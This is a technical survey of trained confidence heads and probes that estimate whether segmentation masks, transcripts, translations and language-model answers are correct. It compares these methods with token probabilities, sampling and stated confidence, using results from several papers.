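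*SAMRefiner* (2025) found that on DAVIS-585, a set of images with rough masks to improve, masks chosen by predicted IoU were worse than those chosen by true IoU, so the head did not always rank the best mask first. To improve the ranking without labels, SAMRefiner compares each candidate mask with the rough mask and trains the head to give the closest match the highest score. Training changes only a small number of parameters added to the head, so the masks stay the same. The training signal is imperfect because the rough mask can be worse than all the candidates. The ranking loss also lets the scores drift from actual IoU values.

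Segmentation networks do have a probability for each pixel, from which one can estimate the IoU without a trained head. Nizar (2026), in *CoRef-DETR*, does this for underwater images. With $M_u=1$ for pixels inside the predicted mask, $M_u=0$ outside, and $p_u$ for the probability that pixel $u$ belongs to the object, the estimate is

$$q=\frac{\sum_u M_u\,p_u}{\sum_u M_u+\sum_u(1-M_u)\,p_u}.$$

The numerator is the expected intersection and the denominator is the expected union. This ratio plays the same role as a classifier's implied loss and is the baseline that a trained quality head should beat. Nizar notes that it is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

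One reason is that it treats pixels as independent. Suppose a network is certain about 100 pixels of a person but unsure whether a hat of another 100 pixels belongs to the mask. It gives each hat pixel a probability just under 0.5 and leaves the hat out. The formula gives $100/(100+50)=0.67$. But the hat belongs either entirely or not at all, so the IoU is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and its mean is 0.75. The formula's estimate is too low even though every pixel probability is right. A head trained on actual IoU values could learn to output 0.75, and a head with bins could also show the two possible outcomes.

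Another approach replaces the score with a set of masks. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) lets the user define a correct mask as one whose IoU is above a chosen threshold. It then uses labelled examples to decide which masks to return, so that at least one is correct with a chosen probability. The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new images to come from the same source, and it does not identify which masks in the set are correct.

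Quality heads can also reduce the cost of labelling. *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020) adds an IoU output to a segmentation network and averages the predicted IoU over the objects detected in each image to help decide which images people should annotate in detail. An object the network misses completely has no mask or score, so it can't lower the average.

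### Words in a transcript or translation

Word-level confidence scores in speech recognition have the same limitation, because they cover only the words that the recogniser outputs. To train a confidence module, engineers align each transcript with a correct one and label every recognised word as right or wrong. The module typically takes the recogniser's internal state and the probability of each word as input. Suppose a person says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the recogniser returns "turn of kitchen lights". The labels are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so 75% of the output words are correct. But the recogniser also dropped "the", which has no label. With both mistakes counted, the error rate is 40% of the five spoken words. Even perfectly calibrated word scores would therefore overstate the quality of the transcript.

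Word scores also don't determine the chance that the whole transcript is right. If each of ten words has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the transcript is fully correct about 60% of the time. If the errors all occur together, in the 5% of recordings that are too noisy, it is correct 95% of the time. A head that scores whole transcripts can learn from examples whether errors tend to occur together.

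A translation usually has no single correct text to compare it with. Quality estimation models predict a human rating, or the amount of editing the translation needs, from the source and the translation. Researchers commonly judge these models by the correlation between predicted and real ratings. Correlation, like AUROC, does not test calibration. An agency that wants to publish translations without review has to choose a minimum acceptable rating, then use human-rated translations to measure how often those with predicted scores above a given threshold meet that minimum.

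## Confidence heads on language models

An engineer can use a probe, a small classifier that takes a frozen language model's hidden states as input, to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. Each layer computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word), so the engineer must choose which layer and token to use.

### Fitting a head

The usual procedure has four steps:

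1. The model answers several thousand questions with known answers.
2. A program or a second language model marks each answer as correct or wrong.
3. The engineer saves the hidden state at the chosen layer and token for each question.
4. A small classifier trains on the saved states, with the marks as labels.

Most of the computation goes into running the language model. The experiments in *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) took about 160 GPU hours for six models, mostly to collect hidden states. Training a probe on 10,000 saved states took less than three minutes on a CPU.

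Their classifier needs no iterative training at all. It takes the average hidden state $\mu_1$ of the questions that the model answered correctly and the average $\mu_0$ of the others, and measures where a new state $h$ lies along the line between them:

$$\mathrm{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_0).$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging $\mu_1=(4,1)$ on questions the model got right and $\mu_0=(1,5)$ on those it got wrong. Then $w=(3,-4)$, with length 5, and the midpoint $\mu$ is $(2.5,\,3)$. The two averages score 2.5 and −2.5. A new question with state $(3,1)$ scores $(0.5\times3+2\times4)/5=1.9$, so it resembles the questions the model got right. Because the score is a distance, not a probability, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report only AUROC, and a user who needs probabilities would have to add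 a step such as Platt scaling.

What a confidence head can estimate depends on which token it reads. Suppose a model samples 30 answers to a question and 20 are correct. A head that reads the last token of the question must give all 30 answers the same score, ideally 0.67. A head that reads the end of the answer can give the 20 correct ones higher scores. The score from the question is available before the model writes anything, so a system could use it to decide whether to pass the question to a stronger model or look up a document first.

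### P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a head that reads the end of the question and outputs P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They used Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

For each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, they sampled 30 answers and graded them by comparing strings. A question with 20 correct answers went into the training data 30 times, 20 times labeled "known" and 10 times labeled "not known". With cross-entropy loss, this has the same minimum as a single target of 0.67. They trained the whole model along with the head, so in effect the head had its own copy of the trunk.

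On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Its values were much less reliable on other kinds of tasks. On arithmetic problems, the head trained only on trivia ranked questions very well (AUROC 0.928), but its Brier score was 0.194. That fell to 0.042 when Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data. On LAMBADA, where the model must guess the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained head gave low scores to everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

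The score also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions had no supporting documents. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. For math problems, hints that led to the right answer produced higher scores than hints that led to a wrong one, and hints copied from a different problem lowered the score.

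A model can have a high P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without understanding the question. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picked integers from that range at random would be right about 75% of the time, so its ideal P(IK) would be about 0.75 even if it did not know what a composite number was.

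### Reading the question with a frozen model

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness from the question alone, leaving the language model unchanged. They tested six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the probes had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83. Training on as few as 160 graded questions gave robust performance, and training on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of 48,540.

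The best layer was usually between the middle of the model and its end. Early layers did poorly, and the AUROC levelled off around the midpoint. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the layer on 10,000 questions that they did not use again. Trying many layers on the test questions and reporting the best one would overstate the probe's performance.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt asked for an answer. These replies had the same label as wrong answers in the training data, but the probe gave these questions lower scores than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong. The probe's score is therefore related to both whether the model abstains and whether it is right.

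Probes trained on trivia did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on distinct internal mechanisms. Probes trained on GSM8K itself performed decently, so the hidden state after a mathematics question does contain some information about whether the model will solve it, but in a different direction from the one the trivia probes learned.

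### Reading a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer. The chain can contain several intermediate answers, because the models often reconsider an answer and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of six open reasoning models and four datasets, three of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. They split each reasoning chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, then found and graded the intermediate answer in each piece. The probe, a small network with at most one hidden layer, took as input the reasoning model's last layer at the last token of the piece.

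The ECE was below 0.1 for 18 of the 24 probes and at most 0.14 for the other six. The highest values were mostly for AIME, a mathematics competition, where the test set had only 30 problems, so these estimates are rough. For the 8-billion-parameter model R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on the three mathematics sets and 0.67 on the logic puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from earlier paragraphs whether the next intermediate answer would be correct. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the probe's ECE was lowest, at 0.03, about 60% of the way to the answer. Its Brier score and AUROC kept improving until the end, so the last paragraphs mainly helped it tell right answers from wrong ones.

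They report that this probe's accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, and take this as evidence that early paragraphs already contain a significant signal. Accuracy is misleading here because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so a probe that called every answer correct would have scored about the same. The AUROC and Brier score are better evidence.

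The probe can also save computation. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe scored an intermediate answer above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the model wrote 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer and its accuracy was 88.2%, a difference of about two problems in 500. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to five percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

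A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special training in long reasoning, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens the internal signal of correctness. However, some of the difference may come from the amount of data. Llama produced only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had more than 6,000.

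### Reading attention heads

A probe can read part of a layer rather than all of it. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) applied probes to individual attention heads. Each layer contains many attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and are unrelated to confidence heads.

Chen and colleagues trained one probe per attention head to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones. They kept the best heads, as many as one layer contains, and trained a linear confidence head on their concatenated outputs. As the language model reasons, it generates several candidates for the next step and continues with those the confidence head scores highest. They report that this produced more accurate final answers than several established methods, including a majority vote over repeated samples.

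The best attention heads identified correct steps with an accuracy of up to 85%, but this may not carry over to the model's own mistakes, because a different model, GPT-4o, wrote the incorrect steps by inserting errors into correct solutions. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong. Errors inserted by another model may be similarly easy to spot.

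Chen and colleagues also use an unusual training target. They argue that labels of 0 and 1 make a head overconfident or underconfident, so they score every example by cross-validation, group the examples into bins by score, and use each bin's accuracy as the target for every example in it. If 80% of the examples in a bin are correct, all of them get the target 0.8. An ideally trained head would not benefit from this, because squared error on 0 and 1 labels is already lowest when the head outputs the true probability that the answer is correct. Binned targets may still reduce overfitting when data is limited, but they also remove the distinction between right and wrong answers within a bin.

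### Changing the answer with a probe

If a probe can detect that a model's preferred answer is probably wrong, a system can use it to choose another. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, do this for multiple-choice questions. The language model processes the question once with each option $j$ and assigns the options probabilities $p_j$. A probe reads the hidden states of each option's tokens, averaged, and predicts the residual

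$$r_j=y_j-p_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. An ideal prediction of $r_j$, added to $p_j$, gives the chance that option $j$ is correct given its hidden state.

The system shifts the predictions $\hat r_j$ so that they sum to zero, which gives $\tilde r_j$, and computes new probabilities:

$$p'_j=\frac{\max(p_j+\gamma\,\tilde r_j,\,0)}{\sum_k\max(p_k+\gamma\,\tilde r_k,\,0)}.$$

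A strength of $\gamma = 1$ worked best. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, and the probe predicts residuals of −0.20, 0.25, −0.03 and −0.02. Adding these gives new probabilities of 0.25, 0.60, 0.12 and 0.03, so the system's answer changes from the first option to the second.

CORAL therefore corrects the main output instead of only warning the user, as a confidence head would. Gollakota and colleagues' theorem suggests this kind of correction when errors are predictable.

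On average across three 7-billion-parameter models, CORAL raised accuracy by 10% and cut ECE by 50%. In one of the models, layers 17 to 21 of about 30 gave the best results, which agrees with the question-only probes. The probe's design made little difference, and reading several layers at once did not meaningfully improve the results.

The accuracy gain could partly come from the probe learning the tasks, since it trained on up to 10,000 questions from them. Average gains were similar on four other benchmarks, so this is probably not the whole explanation. But those benchmarks were also multiple-choice, so CORAL may also be correcting general faults in how the models score options, such as a preference for short ones. The method needs a list of options, so it does not apply directly to free text.

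### A frozen model or a fine-tuned one

A probe can only use what the frozen model already represents. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested how much is gained by changing the model as well. They compared three predictors, all of which receive the question and the answer:

- a small network that reads the last layer of the frozen model,
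- the same network on a model that trains along with it through LoRA,
- a LoRA-trained model that replies to a written question about whether the answer is correct, where the score is the probability of "yes".

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains an adapter, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8, the rank Kapoor and colleagues used, has $2\times8\times4{,}096=65{,}536$ parameters, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. The engineer can switch the adapters off while the model answers, so its answers stay the same. But scoring an answer then requires another pass through the model with the adapters on, while a probe can read states the model has already computed.

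Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 graded answers from six models and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions, both with and without the answer options. With the options, the frozen probe beat methods that need no training. Without them, the model had to write its own answer, and only fine-tuning gave good results. The LoRA model with the written question did best. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked nearly as well as training on 20,000.

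This comparison may somewhat understate how well frozen probes can work. Kapoor et al. probed only the last layer, while Moreno Cencerrado et al. and Miao et al. got their best results from earlier layers. A probe on a middle layer might have narrowed the gap.

Fine-tuning can also damage calibration. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, the fine-tuned predictors had an average ECE of 29.9% and an AUROC of 70.2%. With the penalty, the ECE was 10.8% and the AUROC 71.6%. The drift made the scores much less calibrated but hardly affected how well they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

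Later work has kept the basic method. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 graded answers per model, with a batch size chosen for good calibration. Without recalibration, the trained model's predictions of whether its own MMLU answers were correct had an ECE of 0.035 and an AUROC of 0.835.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains the model's replies instead of a separate confidence score. Its method, ESMA, makes the model's reply to "Do you know the answer?" consistent with what it does when asked directly. In one example, the original model correctly answered "lignite" when asked to name a brown, fibrous coal, but replied that it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?". After training, it answered "lignite" both times. Consistency alone does not make the replies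 accurate, because a model that refused every question would also be consistent.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A confidence head can predict a model's mistakes even if the model has no self-knowledge. Obscure questions are hard for nearly every model, so an observer who recognises them can predict many mistakes without access to the model. A model has privileged access to its own correctness only if its internal states predict that correctness better than an outside observer trained on the same graded answers.

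Kapoor and colleagues found little sign that a model has privileged access to whether its own answers are correct. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct. Classifiers trained on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes from the text, did about as well as probes on the frozen model.

In another test, they kept the correct/wrong labels but replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones, so the predictor could learn only which questions tend to be answered wrongly. It still did about as well as the frozen probe, but clearly worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. A probe's performance can therefore come largely from information in the question, while the fine-tuned predictors also learned to assess the answer.

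Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results are more favourable to the hidden states. They compared their probe with a logistic regression on text embeddings of the question, training both on TriviaQA. The table shows AUROCs on new trivia questions and on questions asking which country a city is in.

| Model | TriviaQA, embedding | TriviaQA, probe | Cities, embedding | Cities, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
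| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.708 | 0.842 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.879 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.880 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.840 |

On trivia, the embeddings did better for five of the six models. This may be partly because they were used with logistic regression, which can fit the training data more closely than the probe's difference between two averages. On cities and three other new subjects, the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that the question's text does not provide.

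The comparison does not establish that conclusion, because another language model might represent how well known a small town is even if an embedding network does not. Testing for privileged access requires comparing the model's own states with those of a second language model.

Xiao and colleagues made this comparison by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When the predictors received the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 72% of MMLU correctly and Llama 66%. When they removed the answers so that the predictors could no longer check them, Llama predicted its own correctness with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0%.

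They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, but the test could easily have missed a small advantage. Always predicting that Llama is right would be about 66% accurate, and both predictors were only three points better. With about 3,500 test questions, the sampling error of each figure is about 0.8 points.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor, the Generalized Correctness Model, on the graded answers of eight models. The table compares it with predictors trained on one model's answers. All the predictors are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. The last two rows are for models that were not among the eight.

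| Model that answers | One-model predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC 0.857, ECE 0.017 | AUROC 0.890, ECE 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | AUROC 0.811, ECE 0.037 | AUROC 0.865, ECE 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | AUROC 0.835, ECE 0.035 | AUROC 0.867, ECE 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini | AUROC 0.853, ECE 0.026 | AUROC 0.876, ECE 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | AUROC 0.876, ECE 0.022 | AUROC 0.877, ECE 0.029 |

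The general predictor had never trained on Phi-3-mini, but it ranked that model's answers better than a predictor that had. Patterns of correctness are evidently similar across models. But the general predictor learned from eight times as many graded answers as each one-model predictor, so its advantage does not show that a model's own states are uninformative.

To find out what information the predictors use, Xiao and colleagues trained versions that received only the question, or the question and the letter of the chosen option. Each addition raised accuracy substantially. Adding the letter to the question raised the general predictor's accuracy by 7 points and the one-model predictor's by 4, probably because the general predictor had learned to apply its own subject knowledge better. Removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

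Giving the predictor the full response helped further, which they attribute to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". Phrasing may be only part of the reason, because the responses averaged 198 tokens and those to mathematics questions often contained the model's reasoning, which the predictor could also have checked.

Averages over all questions are an insensitive test of self-knowledge, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, including 65 that both get right. Using B's results to predict which questions A gets right would give the correct prediction on 90 questions and an AUROC of 0.88, so knowledge specific to A could improve predictions on only the other 10.

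Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data, and compared their scores on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B did. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The scores are therefore specific to each model, but only slightly. The difference could also come from the training labels, which an outside observer could learn from too.

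In their second experiment, they separated the effect of the labels from that of the internal states by giving both models the same labels. They trained each model to predict A's correctness, and then each to predict B's. The table shows the AUROCs.

| | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Training starts from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed, because only B predicted itself better than the other model did. B may be the better predictor in general. If B's general advantage is $g$ and the advantage of self-prediction is $s$, then $s-g=0.0002$ and $s+g=0.0257$, which gives $s\approx g\approx0.013$. By this estimate, self-prediction has a small advantage, but the estimate comes from a single pair of models and training runs, so the advantage could be due to chance.

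A more sensitive test would train identical probes on the frozen states of both models at several layers and compare the results on questions that only one model answers correctly. Even if such a test found a clear advantage, an outside predictor would still be useful for models whose hidden states are not public. Xiao and colleagues' general predictor needs only the question and the answer, and scores each answer in about an eighth of a second.

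## Trained heads compared with token probabilities, sampling and stated confidence

Training a confidence head requires the model's hidden states and graded answers. Many users have no graded answers and can't access the hidden states because the model runs on a company's servers. They can still get a confidence score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from what the model writes about its answer, or from repeated answers to the same question. These scores are the baselines for a confidence head on a language model, as the softmax response is for one on an image classifier.

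### How the other scores work

A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates. The usual token-probability score is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the $N$ tokens of the answer:

$$c=\exp\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i\mid\text{all earlier text})\Bigr).$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score, their geometric mean, is 0.71. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long, but the score is no longer the probability of any event. The score also depends on wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the first token of either answer gets a low probability, even though both answers state the same fact.

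Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model's written reasoning has named option C, the token "C" in the final answer gets a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

A true/false question avoids the dependence on wording. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "true" or "yes" as the score. Stated confidence is simpler, since the model writes a number next to its answer. In a judging call, the same model or another one grades the answer in a separate request, often after writing a short reason.

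Sampling makes the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness. Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia include Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The agreement score for Canberra is 0.6. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how spread out the answers are. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes

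$$H=-\sum_g p_g\log p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. Here $H$ is 0.90, and it would be 0 if all ten answers agreed. If the six Canberra answers used three different wordings (three, two and one times), the entropy over wordings would be 1.50, even though the model is no less sure of the city.

| Score | Access needed | Extra work per answer | Graded answers needed for the ranking |
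|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | token probabilities | almost none | no |
| True/false question | token probabilities | one short pass | no |
| Stated confidence | text | a few tokens | no |
| Judging call | text | one more call | no |
| Agreement or semantic entropy, ten samples | text | about nine more answers, plus grouping | no |
| Confidence head | hidden states | one small layer, at most one more pass | yes |

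Ten samples also give a coarse score. If the model answers Canberra with probability 0.6, the share of Canberra answers among ten samples has a standard error of about 0.15. More samples reduce this error but don't help detect consistent mistakes. If the model answers Sydney every time, the entropy is zero. A head trained on graded answers could still learn that the model often gets questions of this kind wrong.

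### Eight scores for one small model

Alves and Vermeersch compared their head with seven other scores on answers from gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with two billion parameters. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a given passage. A program that compared the model's answers with reference answers marked 81% of them correct.

Three of the other scores came from text-only classifiers trained on graded answers to predict correctness from text embeddings of the passage, the question and the answer. Laya is a small open model built to return probabilities for decisions such as yes or no, and Alves and Vermeersch used it without further training. The judging call and the stated confidence both came from the two-billion-parameter model itself.

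The last three columns give the coverage at accuracy targets of 90%, 95% and 97%.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score after Platt scaling | 90% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
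| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Judging call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The head and the token probability differ by only 0.08 in AUROC, but at 95% accuracy the head covers four times as many answers. AUROC measures the whole ranking, while coverage at a high accuracy target depends on the top-ranked answers. Some wrong answers evidently have very high token probabilities, perhaps because a model copying a phrase from a passage gives each next word a high probability even when the phrase is the wrong one.

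The token probability's AUROC of 0.80 applies only to the tokens of the short answer. When the probability was averaged over everything the model wrote, including an explanation and formatting, the AUROC was 0.64.

Stated confidence and the judging call fail because they produce too few distinct scores. Across 10,705 answers, the model stated only 8 confidence values, and the judging call produced 13. Most answers therefore share a score with thousands of others, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score.

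Before recalibration, the head had a higher ECE than every other score except those of the text-only classifiers. Its Brier score was 0.16, no better than using the overall accuracy as the score for every answer, while the token probability had 0.13. The head's scores were too low, partly because of the class weights in its training and partly because the test answers were graded more leniently. Each training question had one reference answer, but test questions often had several, so an answer was more likely to be marked correct. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference, the head's reliability error fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

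Platt scaling brought the ECE of every score to 0.02 or less, and the head's to 0.006. After scaling, the Brier scores differ almost entirely because some scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones better than others do, and the head has the lowest Brier score. An engineer who has trained a head already has the graded answers needed for Platt scaling, so there is little reason to use the head's raw values.

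With the head at the 95% target, accepted mistakes make up about 3% of all answers. Of the answers left for review, 43% are wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers spend much more of their time on real mistakes. But the 95% is an average over the accepted answers, and those just above the threshold are less reliable. Lowering the target from 97% to 95% accepts another 23.9% of all answers, and about 8% of these are wrong. Lowering it again to 90% accepts another 23.4%, of which about 23% are wrong. If a wrong answer costs as much as 20 reviews, as in the example at the start, even lowering the target from 97% to 95% costs more than it saves.

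These results are robust within the experiment. When Alves and Vermeersch chose thresholds on nine-tenths of the test answers and applied them to the rest, the head's coverage at 95% was 61.9%. The head's AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88 across 100 refits with different random seeds.

It is much less clear how far they apply elsewhere. The experiment tested only one small model, and a larger judge might do much better than a two-billion-parameter model grading itself. The 164 questions from TruthfulQA test common misconceptions and come without passages. On these, the AUROC was 0.62 for the head and 0.66 for the judging call, with margins of error of about 0.08, so neither is clearly better. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and their code is not public.

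Alves and Vermeersch also left out sampling because of the compute it requires, so their results do not show whether a trained head beats it. They cite a 2024 benchmark by Mahaut and colleagues, which found that trained probes typically give the most reliable scores when weights and labels are available. They also cite work by Kossen and colleagues in which probes approximated sampling-based scores in a single pass. If so, a head could reduce the number of repeated answers needed, even where sampling performs well.

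There is more evidence about the calibration of sampling. The share of samples that agree is an estimate of the confidence Nakkiran and colleagues studied, so it should be close to accuracy for purely pretrained models that answer directly, and often too high for models trained to follow instructions.

### Labels or hidden states?

Unlike a judging call, the head was trained on graded answers and takes the model's hidden states as input. The other scores make it possible to estimate how much each of these advantages contributes to AUROC.

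| | No graded answers | Trained on graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.72 (judging call), 0.74 (Laya) | 0.80 (text-only classifiers) |
| Model internals | 0.80 (token probability) | 0.88 (head) |

Each advantage seems to add 0.06 to 0.08, and the effects are additive. A user of a closed model could therefore get about half of the head's gain over the judging call by grading answers and training on the text.

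However, the table probably overstates the contribution of hidden states, because the text-only classifiers make poor use of the text. They receive separate embeddings of the passage, question and answer. A linear classifier adds up one contribution from each, so it can learn that certain questions are hard and certain answers are usually wrong, but not whether this answer fits this question. The random forest can combine the three, but its AUROC was no higher. Xiao and colleagues' text-only predictors, fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter language models, reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88 on exam questions. Predictors that strong might close much of the gap to the head on SQuAD as well.

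The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.57, which is puzzling because the model computes it from the same hidden states that the trained head uses. Either larger models state their confidence more accurately, or they too need training to use the information in their hidden states.

### Stated confidence in larger models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets, after publicly registering their planned analyses. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Whether they were overconfident or underconfident depended on the difficulty of the questions. Most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

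Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The average of nine points therefore depends partly on the questions, and a harder mix would raise it.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for each guess, so the test does not depend on whether one particular answer was right. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between those ranges, the true probability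 rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval. The two groups' guesses were about equally likely to be right (54.2% and 52.8% on average), but the average ECE was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Chat models also rounded 91% of their confidences to a multiple of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models. The reasoning models were mostly newer or larger, so reasoning may not be the only cause. LifeEval is also unusual because a model can calculate the right confidence from public tables, which is different from detecting that it has misremembered a fact.

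Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two methods had similar expected calibration error, and stated confidence was often slightly better. But the models reasoned in writing before answering, which inflates the probability of the final token, so the comparison is biased against token probabilities.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Within GPT-5, low reasoning effort gave 0.141, standard 0.117 and high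 0.121. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367, so a recent release date is no guarantee. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so similar scores can hide differences in how well confidence tracks correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. A constant confidence of 0.827 would have had a Brier score of $0.827\times0.173=0.143$, and the model's own confidences improved on this by 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time. A constant confidence of 0.705 would have had a Brier score of 0.208, and the volunteer's own confidences improved on this by 50%. Although their Brier scores were nearly the same, the volunteer made more mistakes than the model and had a much better idea of which answers were wrong.

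The same effect distorts the benchmark's baseline of 0.1875, which is the Brier score of a random guesser who always states 25%. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24, which is above the baseline even though its stated confidence matches its accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found five models above the baseline, but that alone does not prove that the models' confidence was misleading. On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25% and were right more often than that, so the wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the design intended.

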